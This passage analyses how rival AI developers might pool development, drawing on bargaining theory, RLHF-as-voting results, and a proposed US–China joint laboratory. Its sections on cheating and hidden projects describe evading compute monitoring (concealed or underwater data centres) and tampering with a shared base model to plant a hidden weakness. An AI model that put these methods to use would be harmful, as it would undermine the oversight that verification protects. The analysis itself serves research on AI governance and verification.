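A machine that follows this rule settles a bet between its principals. Calder and Northgate expect a total of 1.8 units, although there is only one unit to share. An outsider who thought H and T equally likely would expect each to get 0.5 units, the same as in an even split. In the cake example, that outsider would think the bet harmed both sides.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that agreement on such a deal carries less moral weight than agreement on an ordinary trade, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and when two people bet against each other, at least one of them may be mistaken. Their stricter test requires that everyone prefer the deal and that there be some single belief that, if they all held it, would justify the deal for each of them. The signal bet fails, because Calder needs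 H to be more likely than T and Northgate needs the opposite. The exchange of the Milky Way for other galaxies passes, since it depends only on the developers' different priorities.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Both therefore welcome a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, although they can't both be right.

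Critch would reply that developers who refuse such bets give up gains they expect at the time. I think the objection matters more to a government deciding whether to approve the project than to the developers, who would each be acting on their own beliefs.

A ban on betting could also prevent useful deals. The overconfident pair with linear utility put their own chances of winning 10,000 units at 70% and 60%, so no fixed division can satisfy them both. But a joint system could run a harmless contest that each developer thinks it is as likely to win as the race, and then serve the winner. They would still expect 7,000 and 6,000 units, without the danger of a catastrophe. This bet passes the test that Gilboa and colleagues propose, because developers who agreed about the odds would also prefer a safe contest to a dangerous race.

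How much the loser gives up depends on each side's attitude to risk. If Calder and Northgate both had logarithmic utility, the machine in the signal example would divide the unit in proportion to the new weights, so the loser would keep 0.1. Each developer would value this as much as a guaranteed 0.72 units. Developers with linear utility could also agree to leave the loser 0.1. Each would then expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 units, which is less than 0.9 but more than the 0.5 from an even split.

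Some protection of this kind may be necessary, because a developer that has lost most of its influence has little reason to stay. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the bet makes an agreement more attractive only if the principals will uphold the agreement after the machine settles the bet.

### A test on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple program that follows the rule. They used a version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which a program moves across a grid towards a goal. Their grid had two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that every move succeeds. The second believed that the ice is slippery and that 20% of moves take the program to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The researchers computed the policy in advance with a standard planning method.

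They first put the program in a world where moves always succeed. It headed for the second principal's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards the first principal's. The second principal's beliefs gave that run of successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while the first principal's gave it 100%. The run therefore increased the first principal's weight about sixfold relative to the second's.

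In a slippery world, the program's first move failed. The first principal had considered such a failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it. A developer that uses this rule should therefore never give a probability of zero to anything that might happen.

Desai and colleagues also simulated how much reward the losing principal would still expect at each stage, since a principal that expects little might want to end the cooperation. In the first world, the second principal remained hopeful until the program changed direction, when its expectations fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first principal lost hope after one move.

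The experiment confirmed that the rule behaves as the theorem predicts, but both principals were sets of numbers, so they could not lie or withdraw. NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published comments from three anonymous reviewers. One objected that the work was not really reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the researchers gave the program complete models of the world beforehand. Another doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The same reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work.

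### What if a principal lies?

The rule can reward principals for exaggerating their beliefs, so one reviewer was too optimistic in thinking that it would stop cheating by rewarding those whose models fit the evidence. Suppose that Calder and Northgate both believe H has a 90% chance. If both report this, their weights stay equal, and we can assume that the machine splits the unit evenly. If Calder instead reports 91%, its weight is slightly higher than Northgate's after H and slightly lower after T. It therefore gets the whole unit after H, and its expected share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Northgate could respond by reporting 92%, and the two might continue until both claimed to be almost certain.

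Cautious principals can gain by lying too. In the original signal example with logarithmic utility, Calder could report a 60% chance of H instead of its true 90%. It would then get 86% of the unit instead of 90% after H, but about 31% instead of 10% after T.

Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve. Principals might also exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement, to obtain a higher starting weight, or how much the machine's decisions affect them. Once the machine is running, a developer might interfere with what it observes. Calder, for example, wins the bet if it can make the signal read H. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which principals remain active in the machine's surroundings.

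More recent research studies a simpler version of the problem, in which people misreport their preferences to influence how a model behaves. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes several attempts to design training that gives people an incentive to report honestly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows their report. Nobody gains by lying, because a report matters only when the system has picked the person who made it. But this method can lead to large losses. In the signal example, it would give each developer an expected 0.5 units, so they would lose everything they hoped to gain from the bet.

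### What if they could learn from each other?

The theorem assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. Real developers may not have done this. If Calder discovers that Northgate is 90% sure of T, it should want to know why. If they compared their evidence and both settled on 50%, the bet would be worth no more to them than an even split, and fixed weights would be enough. If they moved only to 60% and 40%, each would expect 0.6 units from the bet instead of 0.9. Developers who design the machine before comparing evidence may be betting on a disagreement they could have resolved.

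However, a developer may prefer to withhold private information. If Calder knows that H is certain, the bet is worth a full unit to it. If it shares this, Northgate will agree that H is certain, and Calder can expect only half a unit. Critch suggests that principals could trade control for information. For example, Northgate might accept a lower weight in return for Calder's evidence. This should work best when the evidence also helps the machine make better decisions, because the developers then have an additional gain to share.

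An AI that averages the developers' beliefs can miss a conclusion that their combined evidence supports. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem, called complementary ignorance. In an invented example, exactly one of three designs for a safe AI will work. Calder's tests have ruled out the first and Northgate's have ruled out the second, and each developer thinks the remaining two equally likely. Both therefore give the third design a 50% chance. Averaging their probabilities also gives 50%, although their test results together prove that the third design works.

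Some disagreements would survive a full exchange of evidence, because people can start from different assumptions and keep their beliefs even when they know exactly what others think. The theorem fits this situation best, and the bet remains attractive to both sides.

### How close are today's training methods?

Companies usually train language models as though each model had a single principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues note in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that the standard format for training conversations has only one user role, and that training normally reduces people's preferences to a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly.

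When annotators disagree, this procedure in effect applies a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that under ideal conditions the usual reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the average chance that an annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. If developers first replace each set of judgments with the majority's choice, as many do, the model instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win.

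The two rules can select different responses. Suppose 60% of annotators share Calder's values and rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, while 40% share Northgate's values and rank them Y, Z, X.

| Response | Borda score | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 2 |
| Y | 0.7 | 1 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0 |

The Borda rule selects Y, which everyone finds acceptable, and the Copeland rule selects X. The Borda result also depends on which responses the annotators see. If the set contained four nearly identical versions of X, each would score 0.54 and Y would score 0.52, so X would win. A developer that supplied the candidate responses could therefore influence the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

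Later stages of training can give a narrow majority near-total control of a model's responses. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard methods can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, and that the model originally produced both equally often. With mild optimisation, it would produce them in the ratio 60 to 40. Optimisation ten times as strong raises that ratio to the tenth power, so the model gives the majority's response about 98% of the time. Northgate, whose annotators are the other 40%, would then have almost no influence. It would lose influence much as it does under Critch and Russell's rule, but because it was outnumbered rather than because it had lost a bet.

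Several newer methods can represent more than one set of aims. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes some of them, including Panacea and MO-ODPO, which train one model on several objectives and let its operators adjust the balance with a list of weights. These two are the closest match to Harsanyi's rule. Other researchers train a separate reward model for each group, then offer several answers, look for a consensus, or choose between the groups' preferred policies at random. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a policy to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any alternative. The policy can mix several responses if none beats all the others, but if one does, the policy always chooses it, so a 60% majority could still get its way every time.

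Ordinary feedback also omits most of the information these rules require. Halpern and colleagues describe a case where one response is worth 2 to every annotator and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Half the annotators prefer each response. A developer could see the same split if nobody cared much either way, so a single comparison from each person cannot distinguish these cases. Two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions, but they do not reveal what anyone believes about the world.

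Current models have trouble serving users who disagree, even when their instructions say whose wishes should come first. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks involving several users, such as deciding between conflicting requests from a chief executive and an engineer. Most models carried out their instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from about 86% to 62%. GLM-5.3, the best model at arranging meetings, succeeded 80.1% of the time. These tests had clear rules about authority or gave everyone equal weight, but Calder and Northgate would have no one above them to settle their disputes. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

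None of these training methods keeps a separate set of beliefs for each principal or changes the weights according to whose predictions come true. Developers could handle part of this outside the model by recording each principal's forecasts, updating the weights with ordinary software, and passing the new weights to a model that takes them as input. But the model would still predict the effects of its actions from one set of beliefs, so it would sometimes reject policies that both principals wanted. To follow the full rule, it would also need to estimate what Calder and Northgate would each expect from every action, and both developers would have to trust those estimates.

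## Would a pooled project hold together?

Calder might agree to an even split, work with Northgate for three years, and then discover that it could take everything. If Northgate expects this, it may refuse to sign, even though both would do better under the agreement than in a race.

Political scientists have studied the same problem in war. War destroys things both sides want, so two states that agree on who would probably win could divide the stakes accordingly and avoid the damage. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds two convincing explanations for why rational states sometimes fail to do this. They may have reason to hide or misrepresent what they know about their own strength or resolve, or they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

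### Why rational rivals break good bargains

Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 after Russia, confident of its own strength, had refused to make real concessions. Japan's leaders knew better than the Russians how well the Japanese army could fight. Russia would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A developer with a secret breakthrough would face the same difficulty. Northgate might not believe Calder's claim to be far ahead, and Calder might be unable to prove it without giving away the method.

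The inability to commit can ruin a bargain even if nobody has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by punishing whoever breaks it, but this doesn't work if the first betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate, as it would for a gunslinger who has been killed or a developer whose partner has gained a decisive strategic advantage.

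Fearon's model shows when a bargain can survive without a sheriff. Let p₁ be Calder's chance of winning everything if it breaks the agreement first, and p₂ its chance if Northgate does. The conflict that follows costs them c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of the prize. If both have linear utility, Calder will keep the agreement only if its share is at least p₁ − c₁, and Northgate only if its own share is at least (1 − p₂) − c₂. Some division satisfies both only if

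p₁ − p₂ ≤ c₁ + c₂.

The advantage of moving first must therefore be no greater than the two developers' combined losses from the conflict. The table gives invented examples in which the developers are equally strong.

| Chance of winning for whoever breaks the agreement first | Cost of conflict to each | Share each needs to stay loyal | Does an even split hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% of the prize | 60% | No |
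| 70% | 25% of the prize | 45% | Yes |
| 55% | 10% of the prize | 45% | Yes |

In the first case, a race that both started together would be worth 40% of the prize to each, so both prefer an even split. But either could expect 60% by moving first, so neither can trust the other. They could stabilise the agreement by reducing the advantage of moving first or by making conflict more damaging. A serious danger of catastrophe makes conflict worse for them, so it can help hold a pact together if both developers recognise it.

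Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself, because even in July 1914 leaders did not think that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes. He thinks this advantage usually makes war more likely by reducing the number of stable agreements available. A developer that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking a pooling agreement would probably face a stronger temptation than any of those leaders did.

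A pact can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the prize yields one unit a year and each year's unit is worth 10% less than the last, so the prize is worth 10 units in total. Calder and Northgate would be equally likely to win a fight today, but from next year Calder would have a 90% chance of winning. Fighting would reduce Northgate's payoff by 0.5 units.

If Northgate fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 units. If it waits, Calder will only have to offer what Northgate could then gain by fighting, which is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 units, or 0.45 in today's terms. Even if Calder also gave Northgate this year's entire unit, Northgate would have only 1.45. Northgate therefore fights now, although a permanent even split would have given it 5 units. Calder would have preferred that split too, but it can't bind itself to honour it next year. Northgate fights to avoid the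 terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, to states approaching superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war and argues that commitment problems contribute more to that risk.

Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength so that others do not attack it. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A leading developer could do something similar by sharing chips or models.

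Such transfers can also cause trouble if they sharply shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to demand more, and the refusal led to war. Fearon argues that this problem arises only when the smallest possible transfer would greatly change each side's chances. Developers can hand over computing power a little at a time, but a trained model is harder to divide because a partner either has a working copy or does not.

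Some prizes, perhaps including control of the first superintelligence, seem impossible to divide. Fearon is less convinced that indivisibility explains war, since the parties could draw lots or compensate the loser. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. If Calder and Northgate tossed a coin for control of a joint AI, the difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the result.

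### Joint or compatible systems

Developers who build compatible systems have less reason to break their agreement. Torges compares them to two friends who prefer different composers but would each rather go to a concert together than alone. Once they agree on a concert, neither gains by going to the other one, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. Likewise, if Northgate secretly changed how its AI bargains, it would expose both itself and Calder to a disastrous conflict.

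That comparison is too reassuring if a developer can gain by making its AI more stubborn than the other side expects. Compatible features also do nothing to stop Calder from racing for a lead so large that its AI no longer needs to bargain.

A joint system would avoid these dangers and would probably be harder to leave, but it costs more to govern. Torges uses a branch of economics that studies the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. The leading developers already know each other, and either kind of agreement could be complicated to negotiate, so the main difference comes afterwards. A joint system needs an organisation in which two formerly separate teams can work together and settle their disputes. Governance costs rise quickly as more developers join, while adding another developer to a technical standard costs very little.

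Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem of this kind. Rivals usually agree on standards instead. Torges still thinks a few private developers would build a joint system if they understood and cared about how much was at stake, but is more pessimistic about national projects.

A joint system's supposed advantage also depends on who can copy it. If Calder's engineers can take a copy and retrain it to serve Calder alone, leaving may be easier than building a rival system from scratch. The partners could reduce this risk by splitting the credentials needed to copy or retrain the model, so that neither could do so without the other.

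### A joint laboratory for the United States and China

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory because they think the two obvious alternatives, disarmament and a promise to share, would fail. The United States and Russia agreed to limit their nuclear weapons under the New START treaty, and a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals. But the AI models with the most powerful military uses would also speed up science, cure diseases and create wealth, so a country that gave them up would lose those benefits too.

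AI also differs from missiles in that a country can give its rival a copy of a model and still keep the model itself. The leader could therefore let its rival catch up immediately and at almost no cost. If both countries always had the best model, neither could dominate the other by having a better one.

A promise to share models is hard to believe, because a government could develop its best model in secret and give its rival an inferior one. The joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem by staying ahead of every other laboratory. As long as it does, both countries can be sure they have the best AI available.

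Goldstein and Salib suggest merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they call OpenSeek. It would offer the highest pay, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. Companies normally try to keep their researchers from sharing ideas with competitors, but here the exchange would help both countries keep up. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, suggested an American and a Chinese chief executive, with the two countries sharing profits and control equally.

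Each country would get its own fine-tuned version of the laboratory's model and roughly half of the computing power for running it. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. A country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival could run about 10,000 times fewer copies, so having the same model would do little to help it keep up.

The US and Chinese governments are far from such an arrangement. After their summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead, and that experts do not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation.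 One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Goldstein and Salib argue instead that a close race makes cooperation easier, because each side has more reason to fear losing.

### How a partner could cheat

The laboratory's promise to remain the best in the world is hard to keep, because the laboratory would have to outperform every private company and government programme in both countries. If an American company overtook it, China would no longer know that it had the best AI, even if the American government had done nothing wrong. Each government might therefore have to hold back its own companies.

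A government could also run a secret project alongside the joint one. Its engineers at the joint laboratory would learn everything discovered there, so the secret project could start from the same point and would need only a modest improvement to pull ahead. In this respect, pooling could make defection easier than in an ordinary race, where a defector would have to catch up by itself.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will probably need large facilities that are hard to hide. Each partner would have to watch only the AI projects in the other country that might produce something better than the joint model.

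This reply is stronger for training large models than for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret project would still need substantial computing power to learn which were worth using.

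Easy copying also makes theft more damaging. A thief who copied the joint model would get the product of both countries' investment, and neither country could take it back. One partner might tamper with the base model so that the other country's version contained a hidden weakness. Each side would need enough access to check for this, which would give more people a chance to steal the model.

The partners could also cheat over chips. If most of the laboratory's data centres were in the United States, the American government could seize them and leave China with a copy of the model but few chips to run it on. Putting half the chips in each country would avoid that problem, but each government could then use its half to train a better model in secret.

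Even if nobody cheated, separate national versions of the AI would be equally capable but still have incompatible values. Equal capability would not necessarily keep the peace. Fearon's gunslingers are equally well armed, but each is in danger because whoever shoots first has the advantage. Similarly, if the first AI to reach distant galaxies could hold them against all latecomers, two equally capable AIs might race each other there. The laboratory would therefore need to secure a separate agreement about resources or build a single system with a combined objective.

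### Could the partners find a hidden project?

Monitoring known chips would be much easier than finding hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could monitor declared sites with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work that operators say they have done, and could switch a site off as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and ASML is the only maker of some of the machines needed to produce them.

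Undeclared sites become much harder to find as they get smaller. The table measures their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Difficult to conceal, though perhaps not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Has large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size |
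| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits inside a 12-metre container |

In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Nobody was trying to hide these data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out that a government was actively concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

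A secret data centre's power supply might not reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much electricity as 100,000 H100 chips need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that underwater data centres with good security would be hard to find through inspections or images. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes, however, that nobody has established whether such sites could be large enough to train leading models.

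Records of chip sales set a rough limit on what a government could hide. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

The partners in a joint laboratory could tolerate some uncertainty about small sites, because only a project that could overtake the laboratory would threaten it. Under a treaty that banned dangerous AI everywhere, inspectors would have to find every site capable of building it. If the laboratory used a large share of both countries' chips, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have far less computing power and would need much better methods to compete. This protection would weaken if better methods greatly reduced the computing power needed to build dangerous systems.

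Inspectors would also need to watch more than chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, though some are not ready to use. The list includes rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and full-time auditors inside companies. The United States has kept resident inspectors at all its nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, but none has done so.

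In a joint laboratory, each country's staff would see what the other's were doing from the start, much like resident auditors. If well-known researchers were absent, that might also suggest they were working on something secret. But Scher expects AI to do more and more of the research, and copies of an AI are much easier to hide than people.

The technology for monitoring chips directly is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its members to switch off any AI chips whose use they cannot adequately verify. That would severely hamper a laboratory that needed to stay the best in the world. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the United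 States start a national programme now to develop better verification methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either should do after finding a violation. A partner that discovered a secret project would still need a way to stop it or make it not worth pursuing.

### Four means of enforcement

Forethought considers several ways to enforce an agreement between great powers that have no higher authority to appeal to. One is balanced growth, in which the powers expand together in small steps and punish each other for small breaches, so they face many smaller choices instead of a single decisive one.

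Suppose a developer gains 3 units once by breaching the agreement, then loses 1 unit in every later period to the other side's retaliation. If each period counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1, these losses total δ/(1 − δ) units. The breach therefore leaves the developer worse off if δ is above 0.75. But if the breach leaves the other side unable to retaliate, no value of δ deters it.

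Balanced growth therefore works only if each power can see what the other has, both care enough about the future, and neither can gain a decisive advantage from a single breach. The powers might have to deliberately stay vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept its parties vulnerable by limiting defences against nuclear weapons, and AI developers could likewise keep a way to disable each other's systems. Forethought worries that this arrangement could be too fragile, because a power might secretly acquire the technology it needed to break away.

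The powers could also negotiate in stages. They could first divide only the resources they expect to use within 20 years, and agree to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. A short agreement also does less damage if its terms prove unwise.

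But a power that had pulled ahead by the time a short agreement expired could demand much better terms, so a short agreement loses much of the insurance that made an early deal attractive. Both sides would also have reason to race for a stronger position before it expired. If they foresaw this, the deal could break down long before then.

AI might also let the powers bind themselves. Each could authorize an AI to retaliate against breaches, even when retaliation would no longer benefit its owner. The AI could match its response to the size of the breach, unlike the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack. Each power could also install an AI that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement. This directly addresses Fearon's problem, because a government that could not stop the penalty would have little reason to defect.

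The other power would have to verify that the AI would do this, which may be as hard as finding a hidden data centre. A false alarm could also be disastrous, because the device is designed to stop its owner from changing course.

The powers could instead build a joint enforcer, such as an impartial military force controlled by AIs that serve only the agreement. Past proposals for a world police force were unrealistic partly because everyone would have tried to capture a force strong enough to enforce the rules. Forethought suggests that AIs designed by both powers could be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

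Developers would need most of the same trust to build a joint enforcer as to build a joint system. They would have to align it, agree on how it should interpret unclear terms, and keep each other from tampering with it. If they failed, the world's strongest military force might serve only one of them, or nobody. Even if they succeeded, the enforcer would concentrate enormous power.

Forethought also discusses gradual merging, in which the powers combine overlapping functions until they depend on each other. The early members of the European Union did this with trade policy and competition rules, partly to make conflict among them harder to imagine. That took decades, and rivals close to building superintelligence may not have that long.

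Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods would work, but is "more hopeful than not". An agreement can be worth signing even if it might fail. Suppose that one power in Forethought's evenly matched race for 10,000 units has logarithmic utility and is offered an even split. If the agreement fails, its partner gets everything and it is left with 1 unit. It should still sign if it thinks the chance of failure is below about 46%. At 46%, the expected utility of signing is (1 − 0.46) × log₁₀ 5,000, or about 2, which is the same as the expected utility of racing.

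A power with linear utility could not accept even a slight risk of this kind unless the agreement also made development safer. Calder would therefore need much better enforcement than Northgate would before signing an equal split. It would also gain more from cheating, since it would put every extra galaxy to full use.

### What earlier joint projects pooled

Governments have successfully pooled money and expertise for expensive technology, usually because none of them could easily pay for it or build it alone.

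| Project | What the partners pooled | Why they pooled it | How far their aims conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Money, scientists and equipment | The facilities were too expensive for any one European country | Little, since all wanted the same research |
| International Space Station | Money, equipment and experience | NASA needed more money and Russia's knowledge of space stations | The governments were often rivals, but the station did not settle their disputes |
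| Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation | Investment in a shared satellite network | An international network needed many countries to take part | Members competed commercially, while the Soviet Union stayed outside |
| Quebec Agreement of 1943 | British and American research on the atomic bomb | Britain could not build a bomb alone in the short term, and the United States wanted its help | The partners had a common enemy but different interests after the war |

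None of these projects had to decide which partner's vision of the future would prevail. CERN's members could all use its discoveries, whatever else they disagreed about. They also wanted to stop scientists from leaving Europe, and Torges says the laboratory seems to have helped rebuild trust after the war. Torges doubts that trust-building would be a strong motive for merging national AI laboratories, because their work would be much more strategically important than CERN's.

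The Quebec Agreement is the closest comparison, since it concerned a weapon that could transform the balance of power. Torges notes that partners often pool their work to beat another competitor, and Britain and the United States were at war with Germany. Once the war was over and the bomb worked, the United States no longer needed British help. In 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended most of the sharing even though the two countries had broadly similar values. Britain went on to build its own bomb.

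The space station has lasted through much worse political relations. Russia and the United States continued to run it together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly because each depended on the other's equipment. The American side supplied much of the electricity, and the Russian side provided the engines that kept the station in orbit. Neither could easily leave with a working station, but a partner in an AI laboratory might leave with a complete copy of the model. To create a similar dependence, Calder and Northgate would have to divide something that neither could copy or quickly replace, such as the chips and power supplies their system needs.

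## What have AI developers agreed to do together so far?

Leading AI developers have begun to cooperate on safety, but no two rivals among them have publicly pooled their development. The closest they have come is a promise OpenAI made in 2018 and a merger its board discussed with Anthropic in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter for its work on AGI. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

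Keeping this promise would amount to pooled development, since OpenAI's staff or computing power would help another developer finish its project. OpenAI asked for nothing in return, neither a matching promise from other developers nor a share of what the other project earns.

If Calder adopted such a clause, its effect would depend heavily on what "value-aligned" meant. Read strictly, the term would cover only projects that also wanted to fill the galaxies with happy minds. Northgate would not qualify, so the two would still race. The clause would help only developers who wanted the same future, who have the least reason to race.

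A loose reading of the clause might cover any careful developer that wanted AI to benefit people in general. Northgate could then qualify, but Calder would be helping to keep most of space empty, with no guarantee that it would get even one galaxy itself. Calder would be tempted to decide at the last moment that Northgate's values were not good enough, and the clause gives nobody the power to overrule that decision.

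Calder would also have to accept that Northgate was close to success. Northgate might be unable to prove this, and Calder would be slow to believe it if it were overconfident.

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that in October 2026 Altman told staff the company could not risk losing ground to competitors. That is consistent with the clause, which applies only near the end of a race. But a company that is afraid of falling slightly behind will find it hard to stop competing altogether.

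### The merger approach of 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, Reuters reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, reportedly declined both offers.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board at the time, gave more detail in October 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He remembered a call in which the board and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger that would put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever said that he was unhappy with the idea, that other directors were more supportive, and that it went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had contacted the other first.

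The episode is weak evidence about whether rivals with incompatible values would pool their work, because the board urgently needed a new chief executive and the two companies described their aims in similar terms. It does show that a merger depends heavily on researchers, who can leave even if the directors of both companies agree to merge. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he was back within a week.

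### A standards body for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already had a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger one, backed by the US government. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) compares the proposed body with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

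Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace of development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September, the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

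The fullest description of the plan comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. It then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Their proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would

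- support outside testing of models before release,
- set rules for reporting accidents and security breaches,
- spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made, and
- accredit independent auditors.

The companies had not decided whether the new body should test models itself. A US government centre already does some testing, but ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt it has the money and expertise to examine the most advanced systems. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk suggested that competing laboratories test each other's models before release.

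Membership is a harder problem. The body would decide which models count as frontier models, and therefore which developers to assess. 李 reports that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models. Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose the plan because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

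On 24 October, Infobae still described the launch as a future plan, and the companies do not appear to have launched the body by early December. Even if they launch it, it will only set common safety standards, and each member will keep its own project.

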